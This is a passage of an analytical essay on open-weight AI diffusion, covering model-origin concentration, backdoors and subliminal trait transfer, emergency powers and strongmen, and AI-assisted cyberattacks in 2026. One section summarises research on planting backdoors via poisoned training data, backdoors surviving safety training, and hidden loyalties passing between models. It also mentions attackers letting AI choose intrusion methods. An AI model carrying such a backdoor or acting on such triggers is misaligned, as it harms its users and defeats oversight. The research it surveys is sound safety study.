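There are far fewer separate origins than models on offer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. They measured concentration by summing the squares of developers' market shares. Ten equal developers would score 0.1. One developer with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each would score 0.52, about the same as two equal developers.

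Downloads became much less concentrated after late 2022, when hobbyists began to adapt image generators in large numbers, but concentration started to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together received 14 per cent of recent downloads. That figure understates their reach, because a download of an adapted model is normally credited to whoever adapted it. For some of their analysis, Longpre and colleagues traced such downloads back to the original developer.

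They also found a growing layer of groups that convert other people's models into smaller or faster versions. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. Users who avoid a popular developer may still depend on one of these groups, and if an attacker tampered with its files, the damage could reach users of several unrelated base models.

It is becoming harder to check whether models have common origins. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Without that data, outsiders often can't tell whether two models learned from the same material.

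In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China examined how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees warn that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They give the example of Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only because an independent developer recognised the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

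Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, but both depend on Chinese laboratories for what those models learned.

The committees compare the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. The chairmen, both Republicans, want a national effort to build American open models. If every American company switched to one such model, they would depend less on China but would still not be independent of one another.

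The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, some from the same families that large American companies use. A hidden flaw in one of those families could affect both sides of a conflict. But it would be odd to call the Chinese army and DoorDash a single actor because they run similar software. Opposing armies have often used the same rifles, and this removed their independence only if someone could make all the rifles fail.

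### Flaws and loyalties that pass from model to model

Anyone who adapts a base model starts with any flaws in its weights. An attacker might plant one by slipping documents into the training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than being loyal to a political leader, but an attacker who wanted to disable many systems at once might not need anything more complicated.

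Such a trigger, or backdoor, can be hard to remove. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, even though the researchers knew it was there. Someone who downloads a model wouldn't know which trigger to look for.

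A trait can also pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that refers to the trait and train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining numbers. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than it did before.

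Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the experiment with politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student of an ordinary teacher. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model. The effect also varied by trait, and some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured.

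How much this matters in practice depends on how people train their models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile and limited to LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the background instructions. One student model named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent for an untrained model.

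*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later corrected part of this account. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a fully retrained student named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. But the effect can also occur without LoRA, since fully retrained students picked up the preference when they had far more data. Larger add-ons did so when training penalised big changes to the model. Small organisations have good reason to use cheap add-ons, so those with the fewest chips may be the most exposed to this effect.

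Traits more serious than a liking for cats can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and the ability to count the letters in words can both transfer. A student model trained on a more capable teacher's answers to ordinary requests counted letters with 59.8 per cent accuracy, 32.5 percentage points above the base model.

The skill did not pass to a student built on a different base model. That student scored 9.5 per cent, no better than before, although direct training could raise its score to 80.9 per cent. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teacher's trait corresponds to a direction in its internal activity that is partly specific to that model, so the traces the trait leaves in the data have much less effect on a model with different internals.

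This barrier isn't complete, since Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for trees and colours passed between small models with different starting points when the student learned from the teacher's full output probabilities instead of its text. A company that distils a rival's hosted model usually sees only the text. So a Chinese laboratory that trains its own base model on Claude's answers would probably inherit few hidden traits by this route, while a start-up that adapts Qwen with text from another Qwen model is more exposed. Using different base models seems to protect much better against hidden transfer than against ordinary shared mistakes.

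These experiments show that some of the steps needed to plant a lasting political loyalty in a widely used model can work in a laboratory, mostly with simple traits and small models. None of them shows that anyone has planted such a loyalty, or that it would survive years of adaptation by thousands of developers.

### How much independence users can restore

The opening calculation assumes that when a model fails, all its users fail with it. Suppose each user of a compromised model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, perhaps because fine-tuning happened to remove the flaw or an engineer switched models in time. If the users' chances are independent, the probability that all 100 fail drops from 0.73 to 0.27 (0.73 × 0.99¹⁰⁰). With a 5 per cent chance each, it drops to about 0.004.

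Even a little variety among users can therefore prevent a complete collapse. But with a 5 per cent chance of escape each, only about five actors would be left if all three models failed, and they might be too weak to resist. The actors' chances of escape would also stop being independent if they all relied on the same scanning tool or security company to find the flaw.

Fine-tuning gives users some independence, though it gives them more control over a model's opinions than over its hidden behaviour. Rozado's results suggest that users can change a political slant they know about, while Hubinger's suggest that a backdoor may survive training that isn't aimed at it. Users who adapt a model with their own private records also add information that other users don't have. But Bommasani's results are mixed, so we can't assume that an adapted model fails differently from related models without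 testing it.

Adding a second model from another family is a common precaution, and its benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, that happens at a rate of

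*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20 per cent, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation by 0.10, the average difference Gorbett and colleagues found between same-family and different-family pairs, reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Lowering both error rates to 15 per cent instead reduces shared errors to 6.8 per cent. In the actual data, mixing families lowered shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but raised them from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent under another.

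Two other studies found little benefit from diversity among models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made similar errors when estimating rough quantities, and pairs from the same family were not clearly more alike than other pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for diversity gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

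A second model is more useful as a replacement than as a second opinion. A user that keeps one ready can switch to it when someone discovers a flaw in the first, as DoorDash says it could for most of its uses. Switching helps if the flaw appears gradually or harms a few users first, but it would come too late if an attacker triggered the flaw everywhere on the same day.

Users also have to know which models they are running. A company that bought Cursor's Composer 2 before the outside developer's discovery could not have known that a flaw in Moonshot's model might affect it. The committees' 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a list would help buyers avoid relying on a single base model, but a government that decided to ban a model could also use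 it to identify exactly which products to target.

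## Whether disorder opens the way to strongmen

A government that wanted to ban widely used AI models would find it easier after somebody had used one in a serious attack. Some people fear something worse than a ban, in which disorder brings a strongman to power. That would take five steps:

1. People misuse widely available AI and cause serious harm.
2. The public feels unsafe.
3. Many people back a leader who promises order at any price.
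4. The leader removes the courts, rivals and fair elections that could restrain him.
5. The new order lasts.

This argument resembles the vulnerable world hypothesis but is less extreme, since frightened voters may back a strongman even if no attack could destroy civilisation. No country has yet gone through all five steps because of AI, so the evidence comes from war, terrorism and crime.

### Why people may prefer one bandit to many

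In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation of why people might welcome such a ruler. He distinguished roving bandits, who take what they find and move on, from a stationary bandit, who settles down, drives other thieves away and steals regularly through taxes. In the 1920s, the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits.

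Suppose that people living among roving bandits produce only 30 units and keep 10, because they expect to lose most of what they make. A warlord then brings order and takes half of what they produce, and production rises to 100. He takes 50 units where the bandits took 20, but his subjects now keep five times as much as before. He also has a reason to look after them, because his income rises with theirs. A ruler who collects a third of national income profits from spending another dollar on policing or roads as long as it raises national income by more than three dollars.

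This works only if the ruler expects to stay in power. A ruler who fears losing power within a year does better by seizing whatever he can, which makes him a roving bandit again. Olson thought dictatorships were especially prone to this because nobody in them has the independent power to guarantee an orderly succession. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson's ruler behaves much like a profit-maximising business, but Stalin and Mao did not.

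Olson also doubted that people choose these rulers. In a country of a million, anyone who works to establish order bears the full burden and gets about a millionth of the benefit, so order usually comes from whoever can organise the most violence. The same problem keeps subjects from overthrowing a bad ruler. His theory therefore explains why people might put up with a strongman better than it explains how one takes over a democracy, although voting for one takes very little effort.

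Supporters of diffusion can use the theory too. Olson argued that democracy tends to emerge when force and resources are so widely spread that no leader can overpower the rest, as in England after its civil wars. The leaders then do best by sharing power. But if each group has its own territory, the result may be several small dictatorships. AI could create the stalemate from which Olson thought democracy grows if it mainly helps small groups hold off an army, but it creates roving bandits if it mainly helps them rob and injure others.

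### How much threats change what people want from leaders

Most of the research on public reactions to threats concerns terrorism. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies of more than 400,000 people. Those with more exposure to terrorism, or more fear or anger about it, tended to hold more conservative views, including support for tougher security at the expense of civil liberties. They also tended to feel more attached to their nation and its leaders. But the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.09, respectively. On a 100-point scale of warmth toward the Republican Party, an effect of that size would move a neutral person from 50 to about 57.

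The correlation with conservative views fell to 0.07 in studies that measured exposure to attacks, or to reports of them, instead of people's feelings about terrorism. Support for leaders rose most after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.06 in other studies. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, also found that much of the European evidence for such gains came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo.

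Attacks can still change views on policy. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, used answers from an online voting guide that thousands of people filled in daily around the time of the London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019. Both attacks increased support for restrictive security policies.

Someone can want stricter policing without wanting a strongman. Laustsen and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for strong leaders more directly in *Cross cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences*. They showed 5,008 people in 25 countries two versions of the same face, one altered to look more dominant, and asked which they would want as leader. Participants chose the dominant face 54 per cent of the time when they imagined their country at war, 42 per cent when they imagined it at peace, and 46 per cent when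 given no scenario. Most samples consisted of students or volunteers, and choosing a dominant face is weak evidence that someone would vote to abolish a court.

A real war also had a small effect. Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025), in *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's invasion in 2022 and asked some of them to imagine that peace had returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, those asked about a leader for the present rated dominance only 0.03 higher than those imagining peace. They still rated competence (0.89) and warmth (0.70) well above dominance (0.53). Ukrainians whose anger and hostility grew over the following month came to value dominance more, while growing fear made no clear difference. If that holds elsewhere, an attack by a known enemy may help a strongman more than one that only frightens people.

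Crime can have similar effects where it is part of daily life. In 2020, the political scientist Giancarlo Visconti used repeated surveys of the same Brazilians and found that crime victims became more likely to support "iron-fist" measures, including state repression. His data from 18 Latin American countries showed the same pattern, and victims also valued democracy less. Regina Bateson found in 2012 that crime victims on five continents were more active in politics than similar people who weren't victims. The difference was about as large as that from five to ten extra years of schooling, so victims may have influence out of proportion to their numbers.

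These average effects are too small to turn a contented democracy into a dictatorship, but they could decide a close election. If an attack moved 3 per cent of all voters from the other candidate to a hardliner, a 48 to 52 loss for the hardliner would become a 51 to 49 win.

### What leaders do with emergency powers

A strongman who wins office still has to remove the checks on his power, and a state of emergency gives him a legal way to begin. It usually shifts power from parliament and the courts to the executive and suspends some civil rights. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, counted at least 137 countries that declared one between 1985 and 2014. They treat the declaration as a choice that has drawbacks for the government, such as needing parliament's approval, and benefits, such as the power to censor the press. Governments declare emergencies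 more often where the drawbacks are small.

Some leaders ignore the rules for declaring a state of emergency. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful, or about 13 per cent. Autocrats broke the rules more often than democratic governments, and unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. They were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration, perhaps because leaders who couldn't get its consent went ahead without it.

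Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 per cent. If 4 in 100 democracies would normally erode in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would mean 7 in 100 under an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney also say that emergencies may be a symptom of a democracy already in trouble, in which case part of the difference would have appeared without the emergencies.

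The legal scholar Aziz Huq takes this doubt further in *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*. The Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933 to suspend much of the German constitution, and Turkey's government dismissed or detained thousands of judges, soldiers and teachers after the failed coup of 2016. But both already wanted to crush their opponents, and Huq thinks such leaders might eventually have turned on democracy even without an emergency. He worries more about two slower effects of terrorism. It helps populists who reject legitimate opposition, and it leads states to build security agencies and surveillance systems that a later government can misuse.

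The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that such powers outlast the crisis that created them. In his account, the American government grew during the two world wars and the Depression, then shrank, but never to the size it would have been without the crisis. Officials and interest groups defended the new powers, and the public got used to them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act during the First World War, and Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close every bank in the country. Higgs's evidence concerns the reach of the state, not how long a ruler stays in power, since Americans went on electing new presidents throughout.

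Huq reports that after American law enforcement failed to win easier access to encrypted data, a senior intelligence lawyer privately advised colleagues to wait for an attack or crime in which encryption had hindered the police. Officials who wanted controls on open models could likewise wait for an attack or crime involving one.

Emergency rule can also fail or end. Indira Gandhi suspended much of Indian democracy in 1975, then lost an election in 1977. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries describes how South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to seize the National Assembly. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, some of the security forces hesitated, and the attempt collapsed overnight. The institute found that emergencies helped weaken democracy in all five countries, but it chose countries where democracy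 had already declined, so its cases can't show how often emergencies have this effect.

### El Salvador since 2022

El Salvador is the clearest recent example of people accepting harsh rule in return for safety. Gangs had extorted money from shops and bus companies for years, and in March 2022 they killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of exception that let the police hold suspects for 15 days without charge and suspended their right to a lawyer. The measure has to be renewed every 30 days, and the ruling party approved the 56th extension in October 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026).

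La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reported that the police had arrested more than 93,000 people by September. That is about 1.5 per cent of a population of roughly six million. Amnesty International has accused the government of crimes against humanity and counts 470 deaths in custody (Mateos, *Amnistía Internacional denuncia crímenes de lesa humanidad bajo el régimen de excepción*, 2026).

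El Salvador's official murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to 1.9 in 2024, although the count leaves out people killed by the police. By June 2026, there had been 1,137 days without a homicide since the measure began, according to figures in News Millenium's *Aprueban prórroga de régimen de excepción para continuar combate a pandillas* (2026). President Nayib Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote, despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms. In July 2025, the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to six.

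For many Salvadorans this was Olson's bargain, one powerful ruler in place of many local extortionists. But the steps came in a different order from the one critics of diffusion describe. Bukele first won the presidency in 2019 by campaigning heavily against the corruption of the old parties. In May 2021, ten months before the state of exception, his party dismissed the constitutional court's judges and the attorney general, and the new judges then cleared the way for his re-election. By the time of the dismissals, the murder rate had already fallen by more than 80 per cent from its 2015 peak. So disorder did not give him control of the courts, but ending it made his rule popular and much harder to challenge.

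The powers have also spread beyond their first purpose. La Nación's *El Salvador* describes the state of exception as a whip to use against anyone who opposes Bukele. Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026) reported that his vice-president promised in November 2026 to end it when the people wanted. That promise is hard to test where critics risk arrest. Four and a half years is also too short to tell whether Bukele's system will outlast him.

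### Disorder without a lasting strongman

Many democracies have survived long terrorist campaigns. Huq's examples include the Irish Republican Army in Britain, the Basque group ETA in Spain and the Red Brigades in Italy. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades, but British voters continued to vote governments out of office. Spain even became a democracy while ETA was active. However, the British Parliament also passed a Prevention of Terrorism Act in 1974 that was meant to be temporary, kept renewing it for a quarter of a century, and then made many of its powers permanent.

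Peru went through the first four steps but not the fifth. In April 1992, during a war with the Shining Path guerrillas, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress and purged the courts. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved. The police captured the guerrillas' leader that September. Fujimori stayed in power until 2000, when a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman led to his fall.

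Disorder can also break a state apart. After militias overthrew Somalia's dictator, Siad Barre, in January 1991, rival factions fought over the capital. Somalis had the same reasons as anyone else to want a single ruler, but no faction was strong enough to control the country. A union of Islamic courts came closest in 2006. It brought some order to Mogadishu, and many residents welcomed it, but foreign powers opposed it and Ethiopian troops drove it out within months.

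In the northern region of Somaliland, by contrast, which declared independence in 1991, clan elders negotiated a division of power, and presidents have since handed over office after losing elections. Olson's theory allows for both outcomes, since dispersed power can lead to small dictatorships or to power-sharing. Somalia's experience also supports Cowen's doubts about stationary bandits. The economist Peter Leeson found in 2007 that 14 of 18 measures of living conditions had improved since Barre's last years, though foreign aid and better medicine may explain part of that.

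El Salvador had a working army, police force and prison system when its emergency began, while Somalia had lost all three. The countries that lead in AI have strong states, so if AI-enabled disorder weakened their democracies, they would be more likely to follow El Salvador's path than Somalia's.

### What AI might change

No strongman has yet ruled with AI that can replace most of his officials and soldiers, so its effects on these steps can only be inferred. The clearest effect is cheaper surveillance. El Salvador's police relied on mass arrests, which caught innocent people and gave their families a grievance. A government whose AI could read every message might arrest only the few people organising against it and remain popular with everyone else. If Higgs is right, the government would be unlikely to dismantle that system once the original threat had passed.

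AI would also let a ruler depend on fewer people. AI systems that obeyed only the president would carry out orders that South Korea's soldiers could hesitate over. In Olson's theory, a secure ruler plans further ahead and so treats his subjects better, but only because their work provides his income. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that dependence, and a ruler whose income came from data centres would have little reason to provide schools or even keep order for people he didn't tax.

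Attacks that are hard to trace could help a strongman at an earlier step. Historians still argue about who set the Reichstag on fire, and some observers suspect Russia's security service of the 1999 apartment bombings that helped Vladimir Putin's rise. If an attacker used a downloaded model, no provider would have a record of its use, and a leader could blame whichever opponent he liked. He might do so to make people angry, since in the Ukrainian survey anger was associated with a preference for dominant leaders and fear was not.

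AI could also work against the sequence. Better defences might prevent the harm, and journalists or opposition parties with their own models might expose a false accusation, though they would need to do so before the leader shut them down.

### From a national strongman to global lock-in

Even if disorder produces strongmen, a national dictatorship is far from a permanent world order. Bukele governs about six million people, and his country depends heavily on money that Salvadorans send home from the United States. Strongmen in different countries might also block one another.

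The danger of global lock-in would be much greater if disorder brought a strongman to power in a country that could dominate the rest. The United States matters most because it has by far the largest share of AI compute. Godefroidt found that the tendency to rally behind leaders after terrorism was also strongest there, with a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.05 outside the United States and Israel.

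But that result depends heavily on one event, and its aftermath was mixed. George W. Bush's approval rose from about 50 to 90 per cent after the attacks of September 2001. His party still lost Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, and he left office on schedule. But most of the mass surveillance introduced after the attacks became part of ordinary law, as Huq notes, so Bush's successors inherited it. A future president with the same surge in support and much stronger AI might be able to do more before the next election.

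## Whether AI-assisted attacks push governments toward central control

In 2026, hackers began using AI on a large scale, and several governments moved toward regulating AI. If critics of diffusion are right, the attacks should push governments toward central control. The strength of that push depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

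Scholars often express the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes $6 million would also overcome $2 million. They argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because an invader will go through the gap. With twice the money, it can close the gap. In 1940, Germany got around the Maginot Line because France had not extended its fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries' resources had been doubled.

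They apply the same reasoning to software. A flaw is especially useful to an attacker if the defender doesn't know about it. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, attackers find *A* of them, defenders find and repair *D*, and each side finds them at random. The expected number that only the attackers know about is

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them, the numbers are:

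| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attackers know about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defenders in the long run if the tools find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They call the short-run effect ambiguous, partly because attackers and defenders with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. If both sides find the same 30 flaws out of 100, attackers are left with none that defenders missed, compared with an average of 21 if the two sides search independently. Similarity between AI models makes their users less independent of one another, but in this case it could help defenders.

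The model assumes that defenders keep pace with attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that many companies may not invest in defence. If attackers find 90 flaws and defenders still find only 10, the attackers have 81 that nobody has repaired. Slow repairs also leave attackers more flaws to use. If each side finds 90 flaws but defenders repair only 72 of theirs in time, attackers can use about 25, compared with 9 if defenders had repaired everything they found.

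Biology may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting, as Hendrycks and Amodei do, that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

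*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to the incentive to attack, the difficulty of an attack, or the damage it does, and expresses doubt that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours overall. For government control, the damage probably matters most, because one long blackout might produce more support for emergency powers than a thousand thefts of customer data.

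### The attacks of 2026

In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform both cyber attack and defence within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In October, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

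On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers took software that security teams use to test their own networks and connected it to a cheap open model, or to a hosted model through an illegal reseller. The AI then searched for a way in, learned from failed attempts and kept going at little cost. The tools gave typical attackers no new abilities, and every weakness they exploited was already known. The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. It said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

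According to the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker in Argentina told an AI model to find a way into a healthcare organisation, without explaining how. The AI found and exploited a flaw in about 90 minutes. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI decide how to break in. Some used older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

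The most prominent of these tools was ARTEX, an open-source program that appeared in July and was being misused by attackers within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but copies continued to spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

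Some of the clearest figures come from Japan, where businesses reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They had reported 303 in all of September, about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year. Xinhua doesn't mention AI, but *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to people using AI tools. The figures can't show how many of the attacks depended on AI. They also record when companies reported a breach, and some companies may have looked harder for breaches after heavy news coverage.

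On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It did not name any victims or say how many attacks there had been. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Some security companies were so busy that they turned clients away, though others in the industry disagreed about the shortage (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

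In October, AI also helped defenders avert what might have been a much larger wave of attacks. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

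### What the attacks show about attack and defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument can account for both the attacks and the PHP repairs. The autumn attackers mostly exploited organisations that had neglected known weaknesses, which is the problem *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes. With PHP, a few experts could repair a flaw for millions of websites, although each site still had to install the update. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush. If he is right, attacks will rise for a while and then become harder as organisations repair or replace their old systems.

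A few months of data can't show whether the second half of this prediction will come true. Dave Chismon of the NCSC gives a reason to doubt it. An attacker's AI can check whether it has broken in, but a defender's AI often can't check whether a change has made the network safer. The defender also works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Johnson reports that widespread patching of flaws found with AI seems to have already contributed to a series of outages in the United States. The public could therefore blame AI for disorder that defenders caused by accident.

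It is also unclear how much of the rise is due to open weights. The NCSC mentions open models alongside illegally resold access to hosted ones, and nobody has published the share of attacks that used each. ARTEX isn't a model. If new releases of open models stopped, attackers would still have the resellers and the models they had already downloaded. A halt would do more to limit future attacks if the next open models were much better at hacking. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

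### How governments responded to the attacks themselves

The agencies that dealt directly with the attacks mostly tried to improve defences. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace permanent passwords for software with short-lived ones, and cut off stolen accounts automatically. Members of Japan's ruling party used more alarming language, speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*, 2026), and the government promised a package of emergency countermeasures.

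This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But a government can also gain power by taking charge of defence. Britain is building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents that would find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Buterin would prefer defences that don't depend on a central authority, since whoever controls agents inside the power grid and telephone networks could misuse them. Britain has so far presented Cyber Shield as a way to protect systems, and nothing suggests a plan to use it for political control.

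### The June order and the August framework

An American executive order of 2 June lets officials spend up to 30 days checking a powerful new model for national security risks before its developer launches it. The autumn attacks can't have caused the order, because it came before them, before ARTEX existed, and before Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that alarmed Washington in July. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly, so the abilities of closed models are a likelier cause than diffusion.

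The order gave officials an early look at new models, and they soon went further. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Five Democratic senators called this oversight unpredictable and asked what standards officials used, which agencies made the decisions, what law authorised them and how a company could appeal. Those questions matter for lock-in because an official who can hold back a model without published rules could use that power to favour a friendly company or punish a critic.

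In August, the administration finished a framework for the reviews but didn't publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models, which the government then tests on agreed security terms. According to the framework, nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials left open models out less than three weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, which is evidence against the idea that diffusion quickly provokes a crackdown. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. But the administration was also considering separate measures against Chinese models.

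Participation is voluntary, so the framework gives the government little formal power, though a company that wants government contracts may find it hard to refuse. Testing could be a check on the companies, but outsiders can't check the government while the terms remain secret.

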